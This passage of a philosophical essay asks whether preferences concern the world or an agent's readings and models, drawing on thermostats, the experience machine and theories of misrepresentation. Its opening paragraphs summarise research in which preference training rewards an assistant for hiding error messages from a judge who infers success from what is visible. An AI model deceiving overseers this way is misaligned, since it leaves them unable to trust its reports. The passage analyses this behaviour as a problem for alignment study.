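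The function *v* can also go wrong when someone computes it once and then uses it as a target. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a common way of training language models, in which people compare pairs of results and the training procedure fits a score to their choices. The judge may care about what really happened but has to infer it from what is visible. The paper shows that when each state gives a single observation, the procedure learns the value the judge would expect from those observations. This has the form *v*(*f*(*s*)), so a judge with a world preference teaches a preference about the judge's own readings.

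In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can hide any error messages. If the judge takes the absence of error messages as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding them. Lang and colleagues show that the learned score would be correct on average if the judge knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly about probabilities, but they call this case unrealistic. A judge without that knowledge still takes the absence of error messages as a good sign after the assistant has started hiding them.

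### What it is worth to check

An agent's willingness to pay for a second thermometer may also reveal something about its preference. Suppose the sensor now reads 20 and there is a 0.2 chance that it has a bias of 5, in which case the room is at 15. This time, let heating add exactly five degrees for certain, and count a room at 25 °C as a failure. For an agent that wants the room at 20:

- Leaving the heating off succeeds if the sensor is right, with probability 0.8.
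- Turning it on succeeds if the sensor is wrong, with probability 0.2.
- Checking a perfect second thermometer first, and heating only if the room is cold, always succeeds.

Without checking the second thermometer, the agent can do no better than 0.8, so the thermometer is worth 0.2. An agent that only wants the wall sensor to read 20 already has what it wants, so it gains nothing from the second thermometer.

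If the chance of bias is *p*, the check is worth the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so its value is highest, at 0.5, when the agent has no idea whether the sensor is biased. Cyan made a similar point in the 2009 thread, saying that someone who would rather find out about a cheating spouse than stay deceived would look for more information if the chance were 50 per cent. The check is worth less if the second thermometer can be wrong. If it is right with probability 0.9 whatever the room's temperature, it is worth only 0.1, because trusting the wall sensor already succeeds with probability 0.8. If it is right with probability 0.8 or less, it is worth nothing.

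Extra information cannot make an agent do worse if the agent is free to ignore it. In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024), the minimum expected cost for an agent with partial observations is never lower than for one that sees the full state, since the second agent can use any strategy open to the first. The two costs are equal if the best strategy needs only the partial observations. In the example, if 25 °C were as good as 20 °C, an agent that wanted a warm room would turn on the heating without checking the thermometer and always succeed. The thermometer would then have no value to the agent, even though its preference is about the world.

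A reading preference can also make a check worthwhile. Suppose an agent wants the wall sensor to read 20 tomorrow, and any bias will be gone by then. Tomorrow's reading will equal the room's temperature, so the thermometer is worth 0.2 to this agent too. Giving something up for a check is therefore evidence of a world preference only if knowing the state would not help the agent get the readings it wants later.

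Hibbard uses the value of information to argue that some agents will not interfere with their own sensors. His example is a world of three on-off variables. The agent normally observes two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. A switch lets it replace both observations with values it chooses. The variables follow a repeating pattern, except that at each step there is a 1 per cent chance of a random change. If the agent doesn't use the switch, it can always guess correctly, because the third variable equals one that it observed a step earlier. If it replaces the observations for one step, its next guess is right with probability 0.99. If it keeps replacing them indefinitely, its guesses become no better than chance. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the switch.

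The agent in the cold room has a different reason for leaving the candle unlit. The candle doesn't warm the room, so the agent would reject it even if it never needed the sensor again. In Hibbard's example, nothing the agent does affects the three variables, so it keeps its observations accurate only because it needs them. Hibbard acknowledges that once an agent has an accurate model of a perfectly predictable world, further observations have no value. Such an agent would have no reason to use the switch or to avoid it.

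### Noise, bias, deception and silence

The candle produces bias, but a reading can fail to settle the state for other reasons, and these require different things of a model.

*Noise* is error that varies randomly between readings. If a thermometer is typically off by one degree in either direction and its errors are independent, the average of a hundred readings is typically off by a tenth of a degree. To allow for noise, a model must include a spread of possible readings around each temperature.

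*Bias* is an error that stays the same from one reading to the next. If a thermometer has a lit candle under it, the average of a hundred readings will be precise but too high. To correct the bias, the agent needs information from elsewhere, such as a second thermometer or the memory of having lit the candle.

*Deception* occurs when someone chooses the reading because of how its recipient will respond. A tenant who wants the landlord to think the room is warm may heat the wall sensor. If the landlord arrives with another thermometer, the tenant may find a way to heat that too. A check worth 0.2 against an accidental bias could then be worth nothing. The landlord's model has to include what the tenant wants and knows, as well as how sensors can go wrong. Other examples of deception are the chatbot that impersonates the dead sister and an assistant that hides its error messages.

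*Silence* is the absence of any report about some part of the world. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. Because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his model of the house. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines an extreme case, the unobservable decision process, in which every state gives the same observation. The reward still depends on the state, so even an agent that learns nothing from its observations can have reason to prefer one action to another.

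Noise, bias and deception all produce misreports, but under silence, where nothing reports on some part of the world, every reading can be correct, as in the house whose attic has no sensor. Suppose an agent has an accurate thermometer and controls a valve that waters a plant on a distant roof, but no sensor or person will ever report whether the plant lives. The plant survives with probability 0.7 if the agent opens the valve and 0.4 if it doesn't. An agent that assigns utility 1 to a living plant and 0 to a dead one prefers to open the valve, while an agent that cares only about its readings is indifferent. The first agent has a world preference because its model contains two states with the same readings but different utilities.

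The error-model thesis as worded is therefore too strong, because it requires a system to be able to model its sensors showing X while the situation is actually Y. The agent with the valve needs only a model with more detail than its readings provide, even if every sensor in that model is perfect or the model does not represent sensors at all.

A defender of the thesis might reply that the case does fit the wording, with X as the usual readings and Y as a dead plant. The thesis would then be only that a system must be able to model two situations with the same readings to prefer one to the other. This is true of any preference a system computes over modelled outcomes, but it follows almost directly from the definition of a world preference and has little to do with error.

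The thesis still requires a model of error when it is limited to conditions that a sensor measures. An agent that computes its preferences needs *B*, or something equivalent, to prefer a warm room to a cold one that gives the same reading. The formal condition does not apply to a simple thermostat, which computes no utility, so anyone who thinks a thermostat's preference concerns the room needs a different account of preference.

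## The objection that every preference is about the model

An agent whose model includes the sensor's bias can prefer a warm room to a cold one that gives the same reading. P.J. Eby's position in the 2009 thread implies that this preference is still about the model, because the agent is comparing its representations of the two rooms, and these are as much a part of the model as the bias is. If Eby is right, learning about sensor error gives a system more things to have preferences about, but all of them are inside the system.

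### Eby's argument

Eby's argument, pieced together from dozens of his comments, is that people choose by imagining how each option would turn out, using memories and ideas they already have. What they imagine produces a feeling, and that feeling determines their choice. In his view, the real outcome cannot affect the choice because it does not exist yet. A person may label some of the imagined future "how things really are" and some of it "what I will believe", but both labels are in the person's own model. If the person insists on caring about what is *really* real, they are only applying the first label again.

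Cases of deception seem to support Eby's objection. A man whose wife is secretly unfaithful feels and acts as he would if she were faithful. Eby argued that whenever someone's belief conflicts with reality, they don't know it and behave the same either way, so the distinction between belief and reality is moot. Similarly, he said that someone who wants the sky to be blue even if they never find out is imagining a blue sky together with the experience of not knowing about it, and that both are still imagined experiences.

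His opponents accepted much of this. The commenter who invented the case of the sister on Mars agreed that all evaluation happens within a person's model. If pigs became as conscious as humans tomorrow, the commenter wrote, his moral views on pig farming would not change until he learned of it. But they disputed whether this shows what a preference is about.

### Where the evaluation happens and what it evaluates

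De Blanc wrote *The Domain of Your Utility Function* partly as a reply to the thread. He points out that a person who is planning must distinguish their present mind, which does the calculation, from their future mind, which is only one part of each imagined future. The inputs to the calculation must be in the present mind, but they don't have to describe the future one. They can just as well describe how many people are alive, or how many of them have ice cream.

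A comment under de Blanc's post illustrates the difference. Your best friend is dying, and you can choose one of two pills. Pill A cures him but leaves you convinced for the rest of your life that he died. Pill B lets him die but leaves you convinced that he recovered and moved far away, and you occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him. Let *L* be 1 if the friend lives and 0 if he dies, and let *q* be the probability you will later assign to his being alive. The same two quantities describe the sister's case, where the chooser forgets the choice and hears nothing from Mars, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for *q*.

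| Option | *L* (alive) | *q* (later belief) |
|---|---|---|
| Pill A | 1 | 0 |
| Pill B | 0 | 1 |
| Sister on Mars | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sister dead, chatbot calls weekly | 0 | 1 |

The chooser's model contains both columns at the moment of choice. Someone who ranks the options by *L* takes pill A and sends the sister to Mars, while someone who ranks them by *q* takes pill B and gets the chatbot. Eby's claims about where evaluation happens are true of both people, so we can't use them to determine which of the two a given person resembles.

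In everyday life the two rankings agree. Suppose a treatment gives the friend a 0.7 chance of survival and the hospital will phone with the result. Then *q* will be 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, so its average is 0.7, the same as the average of *L*. The averages differ only when the chooser can foresee that an option will mislead them later, as with the pills and the chatbot. Eby remarked that his account and the usual one give similar results most of the time.

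At one point Eby nearly accepted the distinction. A commenter had argued that if people cared only about their maps, they would all want to sabotage their own mapmaking. Eby restated this as the claim that people would want to sabotage their mapmaking if utility concerned the part of the map labelled "map" and not the part labelled "territory". In these terms, *L* belongs to one part of the map and *q* to the other, and a person can care about either. The commenter's argument is as good as before. The error-model thesis also still holds, because a system needs separate entries for *L* and *q* to rank these options by *L*.

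Eby also made an exception for knowledge. When asked whether human knowledge is only of the map too, he said that people can have knowledge of the territory. But knowledge is in the head just as much as preference is. If a belief in someone's model can be about a friend, being in a model can't be what stops a preference from being about the friend. Eby treated them differently because, he said, "preference" is only a label for observed behaviour. That may be so, but it is a separate argument, unrelated to what a mind evaluates.

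Vladimir Nesov argued that a person's model is in the brain, which is part of the world, so even someone who cares only about their model cares about part of the world. If people can't refer to anything outside their models, they can't refer to their own brains either, since nobody has more direct access to their brain than to their nose. The sabotage argument about the thermostat had the same problem, because the reasons for saying that its preference is about the sensor rather than the room are also reasons for saying that it is about the comparator rather than the sensor.

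### The discomfort of choosing

Eby answered the sister case by saying that the thought of choosing the chatbot hurts now, and that the chooser is avoiding this pain. This does little to defend his claim that people's preferences exist because they eventually lead to some desired emotion or sensation. The sister case is a counterexample to that claim because the chooser picks Mars even though the chatbot leads to happier weeks and the chooser will have forgotten the decision. To explain this, Eby had to appeal to the feeling that accompanies the choice instead of the feelings an option leads to.

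The thought hurts because the imagined sister is dead. The weekly chats are cheerful, and nothing in the chooser's future experience is painful. The pain depends on *L* and not on *q*, so a person who always avoids it will make exactly the same choices as someone who wants the sister to live. Eby may be right about how human brains carry out such a ranking, but this doesn't make it a ranking of pains.

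One way to test the explanation is to offer relief from the pain without helping anybody. Another commenter observed that someone who only wanted to feel good about saving the whales could use drugs or hypnotherapy, but that people who want to save whales don't do this. Eby replied that plenty of people do take drugs to feel good. He also said that when we imagine being hypnotised into thinking the whales are safe, we react as we would to a deception, although the hypnosis would leave us feeling fine. He called this reaction an error in the map, but a useful one because it prevents some kinds of wireheading. The reaction is an error only if the person is trying to predict how they will feel, so someone who wants the whales to live makes no mistake in disliking a future where the whales are dead.

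Eby also doubted that the chooser cared about the sister at all. He said that someone who did would have asked whether she would rather die than be stranded on Mars. The commenter had assumed that her life there would be worth living, and offered to change the example so that the chooser went to Mars and the sister stayed on Earth. When somebody asked what would follow if the chooser did ask her, Eby answered that the chooser would then care about "something closer to the reality". This was a sensible answer, but in giving it he conceded that preferences can be more or less about the sister.

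The commenter also made an evolutionary argument. If one gene makes people want to help their relatives, and another makes them want only to seem helpful, to themselves and to others, people with the second gene will look for the easiest way to seem helpful. Their relatives will get less help, so the first gene should displace the second. Eby objected that he had not been talking about signalling. But the argument doesn't depend on signalling, because a person who wanted only to *believe* that a child was safe could get that belief by not checking. Evolution gives some reason to expect preferences that depend on *L*, but only where a relative's survival was at stake often enough to matter, and it hardly rules out the self-deception that Eby saw everywhere.

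### Fidelity and belief

Eby treated Cyan's ranking of fidelity and belief in the same way. He replied that Cyan's map contains the idea of being deceived, labelled as bad, and that in the real situation Cyan would not know about the deception. Cyan answered that the imagined situation already includes not knowing.

Cyan has the stronger argument. A deceived person behaves like an undeceived one only while the deception lasts. Cyan ranks the outcomes before it begins, and that ranking can affect what Cyan does beforehand, such as asking a friend to pass on any bad news. The ranking can also guide the friend. As conchis pointed out, people who care about someone's welfare may know more than that person does. If they know that the person values not being deceived, they have a reason to tell the truth even when a lie would leave the person feeling better off.

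The ranking has a feature that nobody in the thread discussed. Suppose we score each outcome by adding *F* if the spouse is faithful and *B* if Cyan believes so. In Cyan's order, from best to worst, the outcomes are:

1. faithful and believed faithful, *F* + *B*
2. unfaithful and found out, 0
3. unfaithful and believed faithful, *B*
4. faithful and believed unfaithful, *F*

Cyan prefers outcome 2 to outcome 3, so *B* must be negative. Cyan also prefers outcome 3 to outcome 4, so *F* must be lower than *B*. That makes *F* + *B* negative, and the best outcome scores less than the second best, so no choice of numbers works. Adding *C* whenever Cyan's belief is true fixes this. With *F* = 1, *B* = 2 and *C* = 3, the outcomes score 6, 3, 2 and 1.

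So Cyan's preferences can't be a simple sum of wanting a faithful spouse and wanting a pleasant belief. Cyan also wants the belief to be right, which depends on whether it matches the fact. The error-model thesis fits this kind of preference best, because an agent can't rank being right above being wrong without representing both. Wanting a plant on a distant roof to live doesn't require any idea of error.

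Nesov defined preference as an order on lotteries over possible worlds. This definition allows such a ranking because each possible world includes the spouse's conduct and Cyan's beliefs. Eby questioned the idea that an agent acts to "determine the world", saying that it determines only the thing it models as the world.

Nesov had already described how planning with a model affects the world. The agent uses a model of its possible actions to pick one, then performs it, which changes real things. If the model is good, they end up as planned. People can also use a model to learn facts about the real thing that nobody built into the model. Eby agreed with all of this but denied that it made the model *about* anything. He said a round rock may resemble the moon without being about the moon. But the rock has no effect on the moon, whereas a plan for a warm room can produce one. The question of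 whether such a connection is enough for aboutness applies to thermostats as well as people, and Eby thought any aboutness in a thermostat belonged to its maker.

### Values as functions of latent variables

John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, starts from a similar point to Eby but reaches a different conclusion. He imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world a genocide is happening in an obscure country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In another, the person notices mass graves in a news photograph and ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

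The AI in this example has learned the person's estimate of how good each world is. Wentworth argues that the person cares about the world, not the estimate. He describes the person as an agent that chooses actions to maximise the expected value of *u*(*X*), where *X* stands for the variables in the agent's model. Most of these are *latent variables*, quantities that the agent infers from its readings. For example, people value trees, cars and other people, which they infer from the light that reaches their eyes.

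Some of the variables never get a value. Wentworth borrows an idea from programming, where a program can contain instructions for computing a value but run them only when the value is needed. In the same way, a person's model can cover billions of strangers without the person thinking about each one. To choose well, the person only has to compute how *u* changes with the things their actions affect. So someone can care whether a stranger they will never meet or think of is happy. If nothing they do affects the stranger, none of their choices will reveal this preference, and an observer who identified preferences with patterns of behaviour would have to say it doesn't exist.

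Eby would agree with much of Wentworth's view. According to Wentworth, the inputs to a person's values are variables in that person's model, and may not make sense outside it. He calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of input. But he also insists that he wants other people to be happy, not merely to look happy to him. He thinks both claims are true and that nobody has a good account of how they can be. The *pointers problem* is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a model, and what "correspond" means.

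Letting the person rank the AI's actions instead of pictures does not solve the problem, because the person would have to predict what each action leads to and might lack the concepts to do so. Someone in a premodern society, for example, would have no concept of genetic engineering. The AI then has a problem whichever model it uses, because the person's model may predict badly and a better model may not represent what the person values.

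### Ghosts

The extreme case is a variable in a person's model that matches nothing in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person doesn't want only to believe that ghosts are happy, so convincing them of it will not help, and the AI can't make ghosts happy if there are none.

Ghosts also show a limit of the formal condition for a world preference, which requires two modelled states with the same readings but different utilities. The ghost lover meets this condition, because a house with a contented ghost and a house with a miserable one may look and sound alike. But no two ways the real world could be differ in how happy its ghosts are, so the preference never favours one of them over another. If a model contains more detail than the readings, a preference can depend on that detail without depending on anything real. Adding a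 model of sensor error doesn't rule this out, since someone might carefully allow for the unreliability of their ghost detector.

When people learn that ghosts don't exist, they may not be able to work out from their old preference what to want instead. Someone who tended a grave to keep a ghost company might stop, or might decide that the point had been to honour the dead person. The user in the 2009 thread who first said that preferences must be based in the map had this difficulty in mind, and explained that a person can learn something that turns an apparent question of fact into a mistaken question.

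Eby took a much stronger view. He said that a preference for the wings of a plane not to fall off concerns the map, because "wings" do not exist in the territory. People do decide which parts of a plane to call wings, but those parts exist, and ghosts don't. In Wentworth's example, examining one tree tells you something about others, and an alien with a very different model of the world could discover the same pattern. A plane's wings pass this test too, since an engineer with no word for them would still find that planes fall when those parts come off. Some variables in a model match nothing in the world, but that doesn't show that all of them match nothing.

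### Preferences over thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who objected to explaining the whole brain through feedback control, concedes even more to Eby than Wentworth does. In his theory of motivation, a brain evaluates only *thoughts*, which broadly include whatever a person is currently planning, noticing or remembering. It never evaluates a state of the world, or even a complete imagined outcome. A thought is made of concepts the person has learned, and the brain judges it good or bad partly by what those concepts have been associated with. You can't like something, such as football, until you have a concept of it, although you might enjoy it if you came across it.

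This makes preferences less orderly than a utility function. "I'm going to the gym" and "I'm going to the gym to get ripped" may describe the same trip, but one thought can appeal more than the other. Byrnes also suggests that some people would have circular preferences among three prizes. They would choose five lovely plates and ten ugly ones over the five lovely plates alone, because they would get more plates. They would choose five ordinary plates over the mixed set of fifteen, because the average plate is better, and five lovely plates over five ordinary ones for the same reason. No assignment of numbers to the prizes fits all three choices. Byrnes says nobody has run this exact experiment, but if he is right, a person can want things in the world without ranking worlds consistently.

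This doesn't mean that thoughts are always about experiences. The thought "I'm going to the store, and then I'll have milk" includes an action and a result, and either can make it attractive. Byrnes mentions a survey in which some people said they valued the existence of beautiful things even deep underground, where no conscious being would ever see them. He expects others to reply that they have never thought about it and need a moment, which suggests that they may be forming the preference on the spot.

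Byrnes's theory supports Eby's claim that a present response to a thought settles the choice, but not Eby's claim that people seek future feelings. Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would cause very intense feelings, but he is more or less indifferent to the thought of taking it, because reading about a pleasure does little to make it appealing. If his brain ranked plans by the pleasure it predicted, cocaine should tempt him. He thinks nearly everyone has a weak drive to wirehead, since they would like to feel better if nothing else changed, but hardly anyone would give up everything else for it.

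### The experience machine

Eby had one argument that did not depend on what "about" means. He said experimental philosophers had asked people whether they would live in a fantasy world they believed was real. The answers depended heavily on whether people were already living in it, how much their experience would change, and whether their friends and family were there too. He concluded that people have no inborn preference for knowing the truth.

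In a 1974 thought experiment, Robert Nozick described a machine that can give you any experiences you like while you float in a tank, unaware that you are there. He presumed that most people would refuse to enter it, and many philosophers took this to refute *hedonism* about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. *The Experience Machine*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites two surveys that support Nozick's presumption. Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent of his participants preferred reality, and Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 71 per cent did when given a shorter version of the story.

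Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the experience machine because of *status quo bias*, the tendency to favour whatever situation they are already in. In 2010 he published experiments in which participants imagined learning from a reliable source that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave it for real life. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay when real life meant a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered to people above all, far more of them should have left for Monaco. But as Weijers objected, these cases only reverse the bias, because the machine is now the familiar option.

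Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking people about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and will forget having chosen. Weijers asked 82 participants to ignore the effects on others and say which was best for Boris himself, and 54.5 per cent chose the machine. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists used results like these to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their view.

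Rowland noticed that Boris's two lives differ in pleasure as well as in reality. Someone might value both and think that a large gain in pleasure is worth the loss of reality. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and told participants that Boris's best experiences had been split evenly between the two lives. Of the 81 people who answered on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

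| Experiment | Life in the machine, compared with reality | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's story (79 people) | Any experiences you like | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven, short version | Any experiences you like | 29% |
| De Brigard, prison | Far more pleasant | 87% |
| De Brigard, Monaco | Familiar, against a millionaire's life | 50% |
| Weijers, Boris (82 people) | Far more enjoyable | 54.5% |
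| Rowland, Boris (81 people) | Equally happy | 10% |

Only Rowland's version comes close to the test this question requires, a choice between outcomes with equally good experiences. People who cared only about the quality of experience should have been indifferent, and if they had picked at random, about 40 would have chosen each life. Status quo bias does not easily explain the result either, because Boris has lived equally in both and has to change either way. The result doesn't measure how *much* people care about reality, since even a slight preference would break a tie. The other experiments suggest that many people would give up reality for enough pleasure.

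All these studies record what people say about a story, and people don't always accept the story as told. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study rejected some part of the set-up, such as by worrying that the machine would break down. Of the remaining participants, more than three-quarters still refused, though some of those who accepted may have misread the story too. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2018) presents evidence that philosophers are not immune to such biases. Some participants would refuse the machine for themselves but advise a stranger to enter it permanently, so their refusal can't rest on a belief that reality is better for everybody.

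Hedonists make an argument similar to Eby's reply about discomfort. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people who refuse the machine are still pursuing pleasure, because the desire for pleasure shapes all their other desires. According to the encyclopedia, most people knowingly choose the less pleasant option, so Silverstein has to assume an unconscious desire for which there is little evidence. The encyclopedia accepts the weaker claim that distress at the idea of plugging in explains some refusals. Surveys about the machine can't rule this out, because participants have to imagine the machine to answer.

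People may also refuse because they care about other people rather than about reality as such. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, set out a plan to test whether concern for relationships explains the refusals better than concern for reality does. The difference matters for hedonism, but less for what preferences can be about. Someone who refuses because the friends in the machine would not be real may not care about reality in general. They still prefer a life with real friends to one that would feel exactly the same without them, even though they could not notice the difference in either life.

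## Being about the room without a model of error

The formal condition excludes simple thermostats, but someone who thinks that a thermostat's goal is a warm room can point out that a stopped clock is wrong about the time even though no part of it represents the possibility of error. If a thermostat can be wrong about the room in the same way, its states are already about the room, and the error-model thesis rests on a confusion between being wrong and being able to represent that one is wrong.

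A hand around the sensor causes a mistake only if the thermostat's states are about the room, so this challenge needs an account of what makes them about the room.

### The maker's purpose

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that it is sometimes correct to say that a machine has beliefs and wants. He credited a thermostat with exactly three possible beliefs: the room is too cold, it is too hot, or it is OK. *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a blog post on the paper, gives the thermostat's one goal as "The room should be OK". Neither the beliefs nor the goal refers to a sensor.

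McCarthy defended such descriptions as useful because they can help people understand a machine's structure, predict its behavior, or repair it. He thought they were most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. He doubted that they were ever logically required, even for humans.

Describing a thermostat's error in terms of the room is useful for repair. If a bedroom is cold because a lamp is heating the thermostat's sensor, the owner needs to know that the thermostat is wrong about the room. Saying that the sensor correctly measures the heat from the lamp doesn't identify anything to fix. McCarthy's notes include a similar warning from the instructions for an electric blanket. If the owner puts the control on a radiator, "it will 'think' the entire room is hot" and the bed will be too cold. The instructions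 put "think" in quotation marks but clearly attribute the mistake to the control, which had no way of recognizing that the radiator was affecting its reading.

The writer also knew what the blanket was for, and Eby would say that the aboutness belongs to people like the writer. Eby reasoned about human beings in the same way. He said that we can imagine evolution as a maker that "wanted" people to respond to the world, but that the purpose we then see in them is our own projection.

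Purposes also vary from person to person. The manufacturer wants a device that sells. A landlord may install it to limit the heating bill, and a tenant may turn it up to dry laundry. If the purpose behind a thermostat fixes its goal, we have to decide whose purpose counts, and our choice doesn't change the device. Judged by its maker's purpose, a thermostat can be wrong about the room without having a model of error, but that standard comes from outside the device.

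### Function without a maker

A function need not come from anyone's intentions. Some bacteria contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals, called *magnetosomes*, that align the cell with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that swim north along it also swim down, away from oxygen that would poison them. The philosopher Fred Dretske used these bacteria to explain how a state could misrepresent something. The crystals helped earlier bacteria survive by leading them to oxygen-free water, so we might say that their function is to indicate where such water lies. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim the wrong way. The crystals still have the same function, so they now misrepresent the direction of safe water, even though a bacterium has no model of magnets or of anything else that could go wrong with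 its crystals.

L'Hôte (2009) considers the ability to explain misrepresentation the main advantage of theories that base content on evolutionary function. Simple causal theories have trouble explaining consistent errors. Suppose a thermostat above a radiator always reads three degrees too high. A reading of 23 then reliably accompanies a room at 20 °C, so on a simple causal theory it would have to count as a correct sign of 20 °C. On a functional theory, the reading can count as wrong because its function stays the same however the thermostat actually performs.

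Dretske himself thought it a serious difficulty that the bacteria's history supports several descriptions of the crystals' function. The crystals lined up with the local magnetic field, which led the bacteria north and so to safe water. If the crystals' function is to indicate safe water, the bar magnet causes an error. If it is only to indicate the direction of the local field, they make no error beside the magnet, even though the bacterium dies.

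This is the *distality problem*. When a state's function depends on a chain of causes, the function alone does not determine which link the state is about. Thermostats raise the same problem. Buyers keep the ones that hold rooms at the chosen temperature, and these do so by holding their sensors at that temperature, so they have been selected for both. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a paper about indeterminate functions, traces the general objection to Jerry Fodor in 1990 and credits it with a leading role in convincing people that attempts to explain content in natural terms might be doomed.

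The philosopher Ruth Millikan focused on how an organism uses a signal rather than how the signal arises. According to *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, she held that a representation's content depends on its role in the device it serves. The notes contrast her view with Dretske's and point out that oxygen doesn't cause the bacterium's crystals to turn in any direction. On Millikan's view it doesn't have to, because the bacterium uses the crystals to steer, and steering that way helps it only if there is safe water ahead.

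By the same reasoning, the thermostat's "on" signal is about a cold room rather than a cold sensor. The heater uses this signal, and heating does its job only if the room is cold. If an ice pack cools the sensor when the room is already warm, the heating does not do its job.

But the same reasoning extends beyond the room to people's comfort. People heat rooms to be comfortable, and a temperature of 20 °C helps only if it makes them so. If a visitor with a fever shivers in a room at 20 °C, the heating is failing in its ultimate purpose, but it would be odd to say that the thermostat is wrong. Restricting the signal to what the heater can directly change doesn't pick out the room either, because the heater directly changes the air next to it, which may be much warmer than the rest of the room. Some further principle is needed to explain why the signal is about the room.

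On a functional account, a thermostat's goal also depends on its history. A thermostat that came together by chance, like Eby's burglar alarm, could heat a house as well as any other, but its states would have no function until someone put it to use. Until then, they would not be about the room or the sensor.

### Several routes to one condition

Dretske's remedy for the distality problem was to consider systems that can detect the same thing in more than one way. Suppose a thermostat has an internal state, *C*, that turns the heating on. Either a low reading from the wall sensor or a camera image of the occupants shivering can produce *C*. Since *C* sometimes occurs when the wall sensor is warm and sometimes when nobody is shivering, it can't in general be about the sensor's reading or the shivering. It is about the cold room, which both routes have in common.

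A critic can still say that *C* is about the wall sensor being cold *or* someone shivering. This description is clumsy, but it fits every occurrence of *C*, including the one when the visitor had a fever. Dretske answered this objection by appealing to learning. If the thermostat can learn new signs of cold, such as frost on the window, no fixed list of signals will cover every occurrence of *C*, but all the signals will still be signs that the room is cold.

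Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Dretske and Fodor, argues that this appeal to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible. The thermostat illustrates one difficulty. On any given day there is a complete list of the signals that would produce *C*. A critic can say that *C* was about the signals on one list on Monday and those on a longer list on Tuesday, after the thermostat had learned about frost. Dretske needs a reason to say that *C* kept the same subject while its triggers changed. He can't answer that *C* was about the room all along, because that is what he has to prove.

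Detecting something by several routes still makes a practical difference. A bacterium that relies on one cue goes wrong whenever that cue doesn't lead to safe water, so a single magnet can mislead it. An animal that could also taste oxygen might turn back. We can measure this difference by counting how many signals someone would have to corrupt to make the system fail, without first deciding what its states are about. But the count rises gradually, and no particular number marks the point at which a state stops being about its triggers and starts being about the world.

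### Dennett's thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we find out what a system believes and wants by trying to predict its behaviour. An observer who takes what he called the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its circumstances, and expects it to act on them. Dennett held that if these predictions are reliable, the system really has beliefs and desires, namely those in the interpretation that predicts its behaviour best.

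This looks far too generous. Dennett himself pointed out that we could predict a lectern's behaviour by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answered that we already knew the lectern would not move, so the belief and the desire gave us no predictive power. With people, and with many computers, attributing beliefs and desires is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

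A thermostat is an intermediate case. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but he thought even this attributed too much, because a thermostat has no concept of a room's heat or of a boiler. Without those concepts, the most we can attribute to it is a belief that something is too far one way or the other and that a certain action will correct it. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if it were connected to suitable instruments, so its states are about this boiler only because someone attached it to this boiler.

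Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat more connections to the world. It has an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It knows enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping on the doors. Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to something else and have it still work. If someone moved it from a house to a train, it would detect the change and enter a different state. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, although others are always possible in principle. At that point, Dennett was prepared to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

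He did not add any representation of sensor error. The eye and the ear are additional routes to the room's temperature, as in Dretske's proposal. They can conflict with the wall sensor, which may read 30 while the occupants shiver, and the device then needs some way to decide what to do. It might have a model in which sensors can fail, or simply a rule that gives the eye priority.

Dennett's additions to the thermostat rule out the view that its states are about a tank or a train more convincingly than the view that they are about its own readings. If someone supplied all the enriched thermostat's inputs from a simulation of a house in Winnipeg, it would work in the simulation too. The best reply is an argument Dennett made about people. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's movements from physics alone. They would miss something real, because indefinitely many movements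 of the fingers and vocal cords could place the same order for shares. Similarly, an observer who knows that the enriched thermostat wants a warm room can predict that it will buy fuel or seal a draughty door without knowing which signals led to either action. A description in terms of signals would need a separate entry for every way of learning that the room was cold.

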